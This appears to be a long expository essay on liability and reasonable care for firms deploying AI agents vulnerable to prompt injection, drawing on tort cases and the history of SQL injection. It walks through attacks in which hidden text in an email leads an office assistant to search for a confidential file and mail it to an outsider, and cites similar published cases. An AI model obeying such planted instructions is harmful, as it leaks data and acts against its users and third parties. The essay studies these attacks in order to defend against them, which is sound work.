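# Reasonable care in deploying AI systems while prompt injection has no general fix

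## The flaw, the people involved and the duty

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes a passage designed to make the model follow it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. When models only answered questions, the attack usually led to a wrong or embarrassing answer. It matters more now that companies connect models to mailboxes, files and payment systems and run them as agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending mail or running code. No known method rules the attack out. Companies install agents anyway because they are useful, so courts, regulators and buyers have to work out what precautions those companies owe to the people they could hurt.

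### One stream of tokens

A language model takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words in numerical form. In a typical business product, the surrounding software joins several texts into one sequence. It starts with standing instructions from the company that built the product, then adds the user's request and any material the request calls for, such as an email, a web page or a document. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. This process produces answers to the user and also commands to tools, because a tool command is only text in a format that the software recognises and carries out.

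Developers use special markers to separate the company's instructions from the user's request, and they train the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are also input. They shift the probabilities, and nothing in the computation stops a sentence in an email from shifting them further. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of 8 December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C contrasts this with databases. A database engine handles commands and stored data differently, so programmers can force it to treat a visitor's input as data whatever the input contains. He writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails*, an engineering post from August 2026, likewise says that models treat administrators' guidelines, users' instructions and other input much alike.

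David C's example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the tool to approve it for interview, and the tool may do so even though the candidate never had access to the tool. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the system reads while working.

### A hostile email

Suppose a firm gives its staff an office assistant that reads incoming email, searches company files and sends messages. An outsider posing as a supplier emails an employee. Below the visible text, in white letters on a white background, the outsider has written that the assistant should complete the supplier check by finding the current pricing file and sending it to an address included in the email.

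The next morning the employee asks for a summary of unread mail. The software loads the emails into the model's input, including the hidden paragraph. The model outputs a search command, which the software runs because the employee is allowed to open that file, and the software adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then outputs a command to send a message, the software sends it, and the employee reads a summary of the morning's mail. The outsider has taken a file without guessing a password or finding a bug in the mail server. The logs record permitted actions by an authorised assistant for an authorised employee.

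Published cases closely resemble this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a supposed vendor inquiry whose white text directs an agent to forward any email containing the word "confidential". OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the company's own browser agent. A user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Outside researchers reported another attack to OpenAI in 2025, a bland follow-up about "restructuring materials" that asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. It worked half the time in testing with one user request, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).

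All of these are illustrations or the work of people looking for weaknesses to fix. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (November 2025) that it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique in significant numbers. That is relevant to how likely an attack was at the time, but has little bearing on whether a deployer could foresee one.

### What "unsolved" means

Defences make successful attacks rarer, but none guarantees that the next attack will fail. Writing about OpenAI's browser agent in October 2025, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, argued that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining one per cent.

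If each hostile email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.05% per attempt, it is about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives 0.05% as the failure rate for the model GPT-5.6 Sol against direct injections by an automated attacker. But emails reach the office assistant indirectly, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Assuming independence is also a simplification, because attackers learn from failures, which raises the odds, and a deployer who notices the failures can block the sender, which lowers them.

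The two best-known statements that prompt injection may be a permanent problem came two weeks apart. David C, arguing from how models work, wrote that it is "very possible that prompt injection attacks may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. On 22 December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". OpenAI's argument is mostly that adversaries keep adapting. Its admission carries particular weight because the company sells the affected product and would gain a good deal from announcing a fix.

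Neither body appears to have changed its mind in 2026. The NCSC was one of six agencies from five countries behind the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued in May, which lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The advice does not revisit whether the flaw is permanent, but it would make little sense if the agency thought a fix was available.

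OpenAI has become more confident about its models without claiming to have solved prompt injection. In its most hopeful statement, in its March post, it expects "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent. People fall for scams, so some attacks would still succeed even then. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announces warning labels for certain network features and a plan to remove each label once security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk, a standard well short of eliminating it. In *Understanding prompt injections*, its standing explainer page, OpenAI still expects adversaries to keep developing attacks and concedes that its safety tips may not prevent all of them.

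### The confused deputy

The failure in the office involved what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the standard case in 1988. A shared compiler had permission to write in the directory that held the computer's billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the file.

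Engineers can repair a deputy of that kind. The file name arrives in a known place, so the compiler can open the file with the user's permission instead of its own. The hostile paragraph in the office email sits among thousands of other tokens, and when the model outputs a search command, nothing in that command reliably identifies the sentence that prompted it. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends that organisations reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than wait for a repair. To estimate the impact, he suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the office assistant, that means a stranger could search the firm's files and use its outgoing mail. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model.

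The joint guidance describes a procurement case in which an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent took every action. The attacker is to blame for the fraud, but someone also decided to give the agent those permissions.

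### Who controls what

That somebody is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system into use and decides what it can read and do. In the office example the deployer is the firm, which chose to open its file store to the assistant and to let it write to outside addresses. The model developer trains the model and supplies it to others. The user is the employee who types the request. Third parties are outsiders whom a hijacked system can harm, such as the real supplier whose prices were in the leaked file. (OpenAI often uses "third party" for the attacker, who is here simply the attacker.)

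A firm that rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it, so it depends on the developer to make the model resist prompt injection, but it does control what the model connects to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large developers, divides the work similarly in an issue brief. Developers have continuing work to do on prompt injection, and deployers can use established controls such as sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment), minimal access rights, monitoring and audit logs. The Forum's members have an interest in leaving so much to their customers, but the NCSC, which sells no models, takes a similar view. In a May 2026 blog post that New Business reprinted, the NCSC holds humans accountable for the decision to deploy a system, the access it has, the safeguards around it and the consequences.

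The roles of developer and deployer overlap in practice. OpenAI is both for its browser agent, and companies that supply tools or the software "harness" in which an agent runs fall between the two. Users have little control, though they can phrase requests narrowly and read confirmation prompts before clicking, as OpenAI advises. Third parties have no control. When OpenAI turned its automated attacker on a live AI-run vending machine in its own office, the attacker got an expensive item marked down to 50 cents and cancelled the order of another customer, who had no say in how much authority the machine's agent held.

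### Filtering, hardening and containment

Filtering uses rules or another model to detect and block suspected attacks in a model's input or output. Anthropic, for example, scans untrusted content entering its browser agent with classifiers, which are models trained to flag likely injections. A filter on the office assistant would inspect the supplier's email before the main model received it. It could easily catch white text, but a well-written lie is much harder to detect. OpenAI compares the task to detecting misinformation, often without the necessary context.

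Model hardening means training a model to ignore instructions found in untrusted material. OpenAI trains an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a set of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for producing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting and still finishing the original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

Containment, by contrast, sets fixed limits, enforced by ordinary software outside the model, on what a system can do even when an attacker has hijacked the model. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves the company's network even if the hijacked model outputs a web address with a secret embedded in it. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* observes that the mode "cannot stop injections from happening". It is meant instead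 to remove routes by which stolen data could leave. In the office, the equivalent would be a mail tool that refuses every address outside the firm, whatever the model outputs.

Filtering and hardening therefore lower the chance of a hijack, and containment lowers the damage from one. Containment has drawbacks. Most obviously, an assistant that cannot write to outsiders cannot answer clients. Containment also depends on people leaving the limits in place. Administrators of business accounts, for example, can choose which connected apps, and which actions within them, stay available in Lockdown Mode. The enclosing software can also have bugs, though engineers know how to repair flaws of that kind. In its August advice, the NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them and escape.

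### The duty

In the common law of England and the United States, a person harmed by another's carelessness can sue in negligence and must prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others. The defendant breached that duty if they took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The breach must have caused the harm, and the claimant must have suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates.

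A firm that installs the office assistant today would struggle to call a hostile email unforeseeable, given what the NCSC and OpenAI have published. Breach is the harder element. The firm cannot be at fault merely for failing to remove a flaw that nobody knows how to remove, but it did choose to connect the assistant to its confidential files and outgoing mail. The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and the assistant in the example already does more than that. Such guidance does not settle what the law requires, and an assistant with no access to sensitive material would be of limited use. This leaves the question of what reasonable care requires of a deployer who knows of the danger and cannot remove it.

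## How courts judge care when a danger is known and cannot be removed

American courts often judge reasonable care by weighing the burden of a precaution against the likelihood and severity of the harm it could prevent. The usual source for this approach is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which concerned a barge called the Anna C. In January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly. The barge drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

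The tug companies wanted the barge's owner to bear part of the loss. Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the opinion, went through a century of decisions about absent attendants and found no general rule in them. The owner's duty, he wrote, depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent when

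B < P × L.

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The owner recovered in full for the damage from the collision itself, which an attendant could not have prevented. The missing precaution would therefore have limited the damage after the accident had begun. Containment likewise limits the damage after an assistant has been hijacked, and the formula applies to it just as it applies to precautions that prevent accidents.

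### The office assistant in figures

The firm whose assistant reads email, searches files and sends messages can serve as an example, with invented figures. With filters alone, the firm runs a 2% chance each year of a hijacking that causes a $5 million loss, which is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A mail tool that refuses every outside address cuts the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $10,000. The firm should therefore compare the yearly cost of containment with the $90,000 reduction in expected loss.

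Suppose the limit costs $50,000 a year to build and maintain, and staff lose another $30,000 worth of time because they have to write to clients themselves. The total of $80,000 is less than $90,000, so a firm that left the limit out was negligent. In a firm whose staff write to clients all day, the lost time might be worth $60,000, which brings the total to $110,000 and makes leaving the limit out reasonable. The attack, the software and the possible loss are the same in both firms, so the different outcome is due entirely to the value of the lost staff time.

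The second firm could still lose, because a claimant chooses which missing precaution to complain of and will look for a cheaper one. Suppose that requiring an employee to approve messages to unfamiliar addresses costs $30,000 and cuts the yearly chance to 0.6%. This reduces the expected yearly loss by $70,000, so the firm was negligent not to do it. The result also depends on the estimates. At a cost of $110,000, the complete ban becomes worthwhile once the possible loss exceeds about $6.1 million.

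Nobody has good estimates of P, the probability of harm, for prompt injection. Harbours have some record of how often barges break loose. Past attacks are a weaker guide to the risk of prompt injection, because an attacker who finds an email that works can send it the same day to every firm using the same product. Hand offered his formula tentatively, and courts usually ask juries simply what a reasonable person would have done.

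Even with perfect figures, the formula does not account for who gains and who loses. The firm saves its staff's time, while the supplier whose prices leak gets nothing from the assistant. After containment, an expected loss of $10,000 a year remains, and under a negligence rule the victims bear their share of it. An argument about missing precautions also tends to leave out the earlier question of whether the firm should have been running the assistant at all.

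English courts weigh the same considerations with less arithmetic, and sometimes give cost less weight. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman in the road outside a ground. The club knew that balls occasionally flew out, but the House of Lords found it not negligent because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. Lord Reid added that a club which could not play without creating a substantial risk should not play there, and that he would disregard the difficulty of the remedy. On Lord Reid's view, the second firm might lose if a court thought its 2% risk substantial. However, the Compensation Act 2006 now allows courts to consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent a desirable activity.

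### Industry custom

A deployer might argue that hardly anyone else limits their agents so tightly. Hand had dealt with that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, in fair weather. They then met a gale and two barges sank. A forecast broadcast that evening would have persuaded prudent masters to take shelter, and four other tows had already done so after an earlier, milder forecast. The two tugs missed the evening broadcast because the only radio receivers aboard belonged to the masters and did not work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios.

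Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "courts must in the end say what is required".

The facts favored the claimants more than those famous phrases suggest. Practice was mixed, so the claimants did not have to overcome a settled custom. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Both masters testified that they would have turned back had they heard the forecast, though one was answering a loaded question. A claimant suing the firm would want similar evidence showing that some deployers restrict outgoing mail, what the restriction costs them, and that it would have stopped this attack. Without it, common practice remains good evidence of reasonable care, as Hand accepted.

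English courts defer more to custom when the defendant exercises a professional skill. Under *Bolam* (1957), professionals are usually not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) lets a court reject such a practice if it does not withstand logical analysis. A deployer who relied on *Bolam* would first have to show that a responsible body of opinion on configuring agents exists.

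### The attacker's crime

A deployer can seldom avoid liability in American courts by blaming the criminal who wrote the email if the risk of that kind of crime is the reason the precaution was needed. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law published by the American Law Institute, states this rule in section 449. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable to a tenant attacked by an intruder in a hallway. The landlord had let the building's security lapse while assaults and robberies there increased.

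The rule has limits. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, quotes a warning in the later Restatement that a great deal of ordinary business gives wrongdoers a chance to do harm. Judges can therefore decide, before a case reaches a jury, that the defendant owed no duty. Car dealers, for instance, do not have to check whether their customers hold valid licences. Ramakrishnan is discussing developers whose models are misused by criminals. A deployer looks more like the landlord, because the attacker reaches the victim through a system that the deployer runs.

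English courts, by contrast, recognise no general duty to protect people from a stranger's crime. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner, who did not know about the vandals, was not liable. The recognised exceptions include cases where the defendant created the danger, had control over the wrongdoer or took on responsibility for protecting the claimant. A claimant in the office case would argue that the firm created a danger by giving an assistant vulnerable to prompt injection access to both confidential files and outgoing mail.

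### What knowing about the flaw changes

Abungu (2026) expects claimants in cases about AI agents to describe the risk in general terms, and defendants to dwell on the particular mishap and call it unforeseeable. Given the published warnings, the general description ought to prevail in most prompt injection cases, even though nobody could have predicted the wording of the false supplier's email. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may go further and treat even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

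Harm can be foreseeable without anyone being at fault. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, points out that liability in negligence arises only from objectively unreasonable risk-taking. *Latimer v AEC* (1953) is a close English parallel, in which the defendant knew about a danger and could not remove it in time. Rain flooded a factory and left an oily film on the floor. The owners spread all the sawdust they had, but a worker slipped on an untreated patch. The House of Lords held that the owners had not been negligent in keeping the factory open.

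A deployer that has sensibly limited what its assistant can do can make the same argument, that the remaining danger did not oblige it to switch the system off. The argument is much weaker for a deployer that connected the assistant to everything and bought a filter, because it chose those permissions knowing of the flaw. Relying on the model to resist injected instructions is also harder to justify the more firmly experts say that the model cannot be fixed.

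Liability also gives a firm a reason not to test its assistant, since a record of 40 successful attacks is evidence for whoever sues it. Ramakrishnan worries that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, and concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing them. Deployers probably have less reason to avoid testing for prompt injection, because the flaw is so well publicised that a court can find they should have known about it whether or not they tested. Foley & Lardner, an American law firm, advises companies to test for prompt injection in their own setting, but says it is unclear whether a failure to test would lead to a claim in negligence, in product liability or under some future law.

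### Defective designs and unavoidable dangers

Product liability applies mainly to sellers. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes it as strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for injuries from the foreseeable use of products with defective designs, manufacture or accompanying information. A firm that runs an assistant for its own staff does not sell it, so these claims mainly concern model developers, software vendors and deployers that supply agents to customers. It is unclear whether product liability applies to AI at all, since, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

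The term "strict liability" is also a little misleading for product designs. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* describes this 1998 test as more like negligence than strict liability. Some states still consider how safe an ordinary consumer would expect the product to be, either instead of this test or alongside it.

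Because nobody has built a model that is immune to prompt injection, a claimant's obvious alternative design is the same agent with narrower powers. The seller will reply that this is a different and less useful product. Courts have some sympathy for that reply. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court observed that two more wheels and a cab would make a motorcycle safer, but it would no longer be a motorcycle. The reply is strong if the claimant proposes a complete ban on outside mail in a product sold for writing to clients. It is much weaker if the claimant proposes shipping the product with outside mail turned off, since customers who need it can turn it on.

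Sellers may prefer to argue that agents are "unavoidably unsafe". Comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) uses the term for products that nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its main example is the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injuries but was given to people who would otherwise have died of the disease. Such a product is not defective if it is properly prepared and carries a proper warning. Courts have applied the comment mostly to drugs and medical products.

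A bare language model fits the description fairly well if its developer warns clearly about prompt injection, but an agent with wide powers does not. The vaccine's danger could not be separated from its benefit, whereas most of the agent's danger comes from access that somebody chose to give it. The vaccine also endangered the patient, who stood to benefit from it and whose doctor could pass on the warning. The agent can harm outsiders such as the supplier whose prices leak, who never agreed to the risk and may not know that the assistant exists.

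Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests avoiding the search for an alternative design by classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a seller is liable however careful it was. This might help in cases involving a badly trained model, but it does little for prompt injection, which affects every copy of a model, including those trained exactly as the developer intended.

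In England, a product is defective under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The Act covers personal injury and damage to private property, so a leaked price list falls outside it. Producers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect when they supplied the product, but prompt injection is too well known for that defence to apply.

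### Causation, money and data

A claimant who proves carelessness must still prove that it caused the harm. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil complains that developers are currently liable only for omitting well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the problem. This is hard to prove for a missing filter, because an average catch rate is weak evidence that the filter would have caught one carefully written email. Claimants can more easily prove that containment would have worked, because a mail tool that refuses all outside addresses would have refused the one used in the attack. They therefore have a tactical reason to complain about missing limits rather than missing filters, whatever the merits of each.

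Courts will also face several defendants who blame one another. *Acting with AI* (2026) rejects both the idea that an AI system's autonomous action breaks the chain of responsibility and the idea that one party must bear all of it. Courts can already divide a loss among wrongdoers, or hold each liable for the whole and leave them to settle their shares among themselves. Herbosch thinks the uncertainty about what caused the harm is familiar too. Courts have found ways to decide medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have cured the patient.

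The type of harm is a bigger obstacle, because most of the harm a hijacked office assistant can do is purely economic. If the leaked prices cost the real supplier a contract, for example, no one is injured and no property is damaged. Courts restrict negligence claims for such losses, partly because one mistake can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people and partly because businesses can allocate the risk by contract. Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole". In his example, a developer negligently releases a sales agent that defrauds a consumer, and no one is liable under existing negligence doctrine.

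The best-known decision in favour of claimants is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Criminals stole the personal and financial details of about 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a hospital group, and used some of the details to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer that collects such data and stores it on computers connected to the internet must take reasonable care to protect it. The thieves' crime did not remove the duty, because poor security had made the crime possible. The rule on economic loss did not bar the claim either, because the duty existed independently of any contract. The court decided only whether the case could go ahead and did not find that UPMC had been careless.

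*Dittman* would help the firm's own employees if the assistant leaked their bank details. It would help the supplier less, because the supplier did not have to provide personal data as a condition of employment and could have negotiated a confidentiality clause. Courts in other states offer less protection. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty to protect personal information after an official mistakenly emailed thousands of people's details to about 1,000 recipients.

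English claimants usually rely on data protection legislation. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), which followed an attack on a retailer's systems, the High Court dismissed the negligence claim because legislation already imposed the relevant duties. It also rejected a claim for misuse of private information, which requires a positive act by the defendant, because the retailer had only failed to keep hackers out. That distinction might be harder to draw when an assistant is hijacked, because the firm's own software finds and sends the file.

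### Liability without fault

Some attacks will succeed even when the deployer took reasonable care, and the victims will then have no claim in negligence. Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026) that if reasonable care in using agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, AI companies and the users of agents have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

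In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) thinks American law already has a better approach. Courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. LawAI defines these as unusual activities that carry a high risk even when people take reasonable care. Porcaro would extend strict liability to advanced AI because its risk to digital infrastructure cannot be fully mitigated.

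One argument for strict liability is that it is fair. In *Powell v Fall*, an English decision of 1880, sparks from a traction engine had set fire to a stack of hay. The court said that the user of a dangerous machine "should pay for the damage which it occasions", and that if the machine did not earn enough to cover the damage, the public was better off without it. *Just Strict Liability* argues instead that people owe one another attention, and that someone who hands that work to a machine that lacks a person's perception and judgment has let others down, even if the decision to use the machine was reasonable. For example, an employee reading the false supplier's email might have found the request odd.

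There is also an economic argument for strict liability. A firm that must pay for every loss will weigh the assistant's total harm against its total benefit, and may run it less or not at all, whereas a firm liable only for carelessness can ignore the harm that remains once its precautions are adequate. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also wants changes that would make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. Desai, in *'Strict liability'*, argues that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies hoping to profit.

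In the fullest reply, Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers create large benefits they are not paid for, so making them pay for every harm would suppress useful work. A developer liable whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine would train its model to refuse far too many honest questions. Weil proposes subsidising beneficial development separately. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would have reason to block the particular answers that might get it sued.

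He also sees doctrinal problems with treating powerful AI as abnormally dangerous. The Third Restatement excludes activities in common usage from that category, and powerful AI is becoming more common. He also finds it implausible to call a generally useful ability, such as sending email efficiently, abnormally dangerous.

These objections are weaker against deployers than against developers. The firm in the example keeps much of its assistant's benefit, in saved staff time, and can reduce its exposure by granting the assistant less access. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally protected sellers of dangerous items, but not users, from this kind of strict liability, and a deployer is a user. However, the point about common usage applies to both developers and deployers, and an office assistant that summarises email is very different from blasting, so an American court would probably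 refuse to put the two in the same category.

Ramakrishnan would rather reform negligence law. He argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care against releasing agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, even if the harm is only financial or emotional. He would also let a claimant reach the jury by proving that a model clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness. Both proposals fit prompt injection imperfectly. A hijacked assistant is more like an employee deceived by a fraudster than one who steals. And a malfunction is good evidence of carelessness only if careful people rarely suffer one, which is not true of a flaw that no known precaution eliminates. He also describes a more aggressive version of the second proposal, in which the defendant would have to prove that it took care once a malfunction was shown. A deployer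 would then need records showing which limits it had set and why.

Herbosch is less worried than either camp, arguing that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs targeted refinements, mainly where systems are very complex or pass on large benefits to others. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single rule will work and would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and legislation depending on the use and the harm. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) looks beyond lawsuits to immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, and to no-fault compensation for victims. No-fault compensation would most directly address the losses that remain despite reasonable care, but deployers would need some other incentive to be careful.

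English judges have much less freedom to adopt strict liability. The rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) makes an occupier liable when something dangerous escapes from its land, but later decisions limit the rule to damage to other people's land, and in *Read v Lyons* (1947) the House of Lords refused to extend it to dangerous activities in general. An English court would almost certainly need new legislation from Parliament before it could hold a careful deployer liable for a leaked file.

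## SQL injection: how a known fix became an expected precaution

Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor to a website sends an unauthorized command to its database. SQL is the language most programs use to give commands to databases. Regulators have brought cases over SQL injection since 2003, and these may at first seem to be a precedent for holding a deployer responsible when an attacker hijacks its AI assistant.

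### One query, written two ways

Suppose a company's website has a staff directory. A visitor types an extension number, and the site's program pastes it onto the end of a half-written command. For extension 4021 the database receives:

```
SELECT name FROM directory WHERE extension = 4021
```

The database returns one name. But a visitor can also type `4021 OR 1=1`, and the program pastes that in too:

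```
SELECT name FROM directory WHERE extension = 4021 OR 1=1
```

Because 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the database returns the name of everyone in the company. The program inserted the visitor's text into the command before sending it to the database, and nothing in the command marks which characters the programmer wrote. A list of names is fairly harmless, but the same method works on a table of card numbers.

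The repair is a parameterised query, in which the programmer writes the whole command in advance and leaves a placeholder for the visitor's text:

```
SELECT name FROM directory WHERE extension = ?
```

The program sends the visitor's text separately from the command. The database engine first parses the command, which establishes that it must search one table and compare one column with one value. It then fills in the value. Because parsing is already finished, the word OR in the visitor's text cannot add a condition. Depending on the product, the engine may reject `4021 OR 1=1` as not a number or look for a matching extension, but it will not return the whole list.

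With placeholders, the programmer does not have to predict what attackers will type, and legitimate searches work as before. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table, so where a visitor's choice determines the table, the programmer has to check that choice against a fixed list.

### Twelve years from description to peak

The first documented account of SQL injection, rain.forest.puppy's *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998), showed how to add a second command to a query on Microsoft's database server. It appeared on Christmas Day in *Phrack*, an online magazine for hackers. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) gives the author's real name as Jeff Forristal. A colleague had already told Microsoft about the technique, and by rain.forest.puppy's account the company answered that it was not a problem.

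Some of Microsoft's web scripts already used a defence called escaping. Quotation marks in SQL show where a piece of text begins and ends, so an attacker who types one can end the text early and add a command. The scripts doubled any quotation mark that a visitor typed, so the database read it as an apostrophe. But numbers in SQL have no quotation marks around them, so an attacker could add a command to a search by phone number without typing one, as rain.forest.puppy pointed out. In a later mailing-list post, he described a web forum that took the name of a database table from the page's address. When he changed "general" to "rfp" in the address, the site returned a message that it had no table called rfp.

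The 1998 article recommended escaping input carefully and checking that numbers contained only digits. It added that it was "best of all" to stop building raw SQL from visitors' input and instead pass that input as parameters to procedures stored on the database server. So the fix was public from the start, but the article listed it last, after patches that took less work.

Some programmers preferred the patches, or used blocklists, which refuse input containing suspicious words or characters. Blocking apostrophes turns away customers called O'Brien, but allowing them may leave a way in for attackers. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI were still arguing against cleaning up input as a defence, calling such techniques "brittle", hard to enforce at scale and often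 easy to bypass.

MySQL, a widely used free database, gained support for prepared statements, the mechanism behind parameterised queries, in 2004. By 2007 some security specialists were calling SQL injection an "unforgivable" flaw. Yet according to David C, attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had dealt with the danger. He credits a decade of leaks with producing better defaults. Many programming libraries now use parameters unless the programmer deliberately avoids them, so a programmer in a hurry usually writes safe queries.

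How common SQL injection is today depends on how it is measured. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. MITRE, an American non-profit, scores each type of weakness by how often it appears in public vulnerability reports and how severe the reported vulnerabilities are. The 2025 list covers 39,080 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

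Confirmed attacks are much rarer. MITRE matched only four SQL injection flaws to the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, compared with 20 flaws that let an attacker run operating-system commands. SQL injection is not in the top ten in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which ranks weaknesses by that catalogue alone, though MITRE cautions that some kinds of attack are harder to detect than others. David C describes SQL injection as "now rarely seen in websites". This is consistent with MITRE's count of reported flaws, which covers software of every kind, including obscure products. Neither source gives the share of websites that remain vulnerable.

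### How the legal expectation hardened

In June 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with the clothing company Guess. A visitor to the company's website had used SQL injection in February 2002 to read customers' card numbers. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003), the FTC alleged that Guess had not tested the site for such weaknesses, lacked adequate security policies and had not taken reasonable steps to keep visitors out of sensitive tables. The FTC said the remedy was already available. Experts had warned about attacks on web applications since at least 1997, a security organisation had published free countermeasures in 1998, and reports of successful attacks had begun in 2000.

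The legal charge, however, concerned what Guess had told its customers. Guess said in its privacy policy that it stored card details in unreadable, encrypted form "at all times", which was untrue. It also advertised the site's SSL encryption, which protects data on the way to a website but does not stop a malicious query. Guess settled without admitting a violation. The FTC required it to set up a security programme and have an independent professional certify it within a year and every two years after that.

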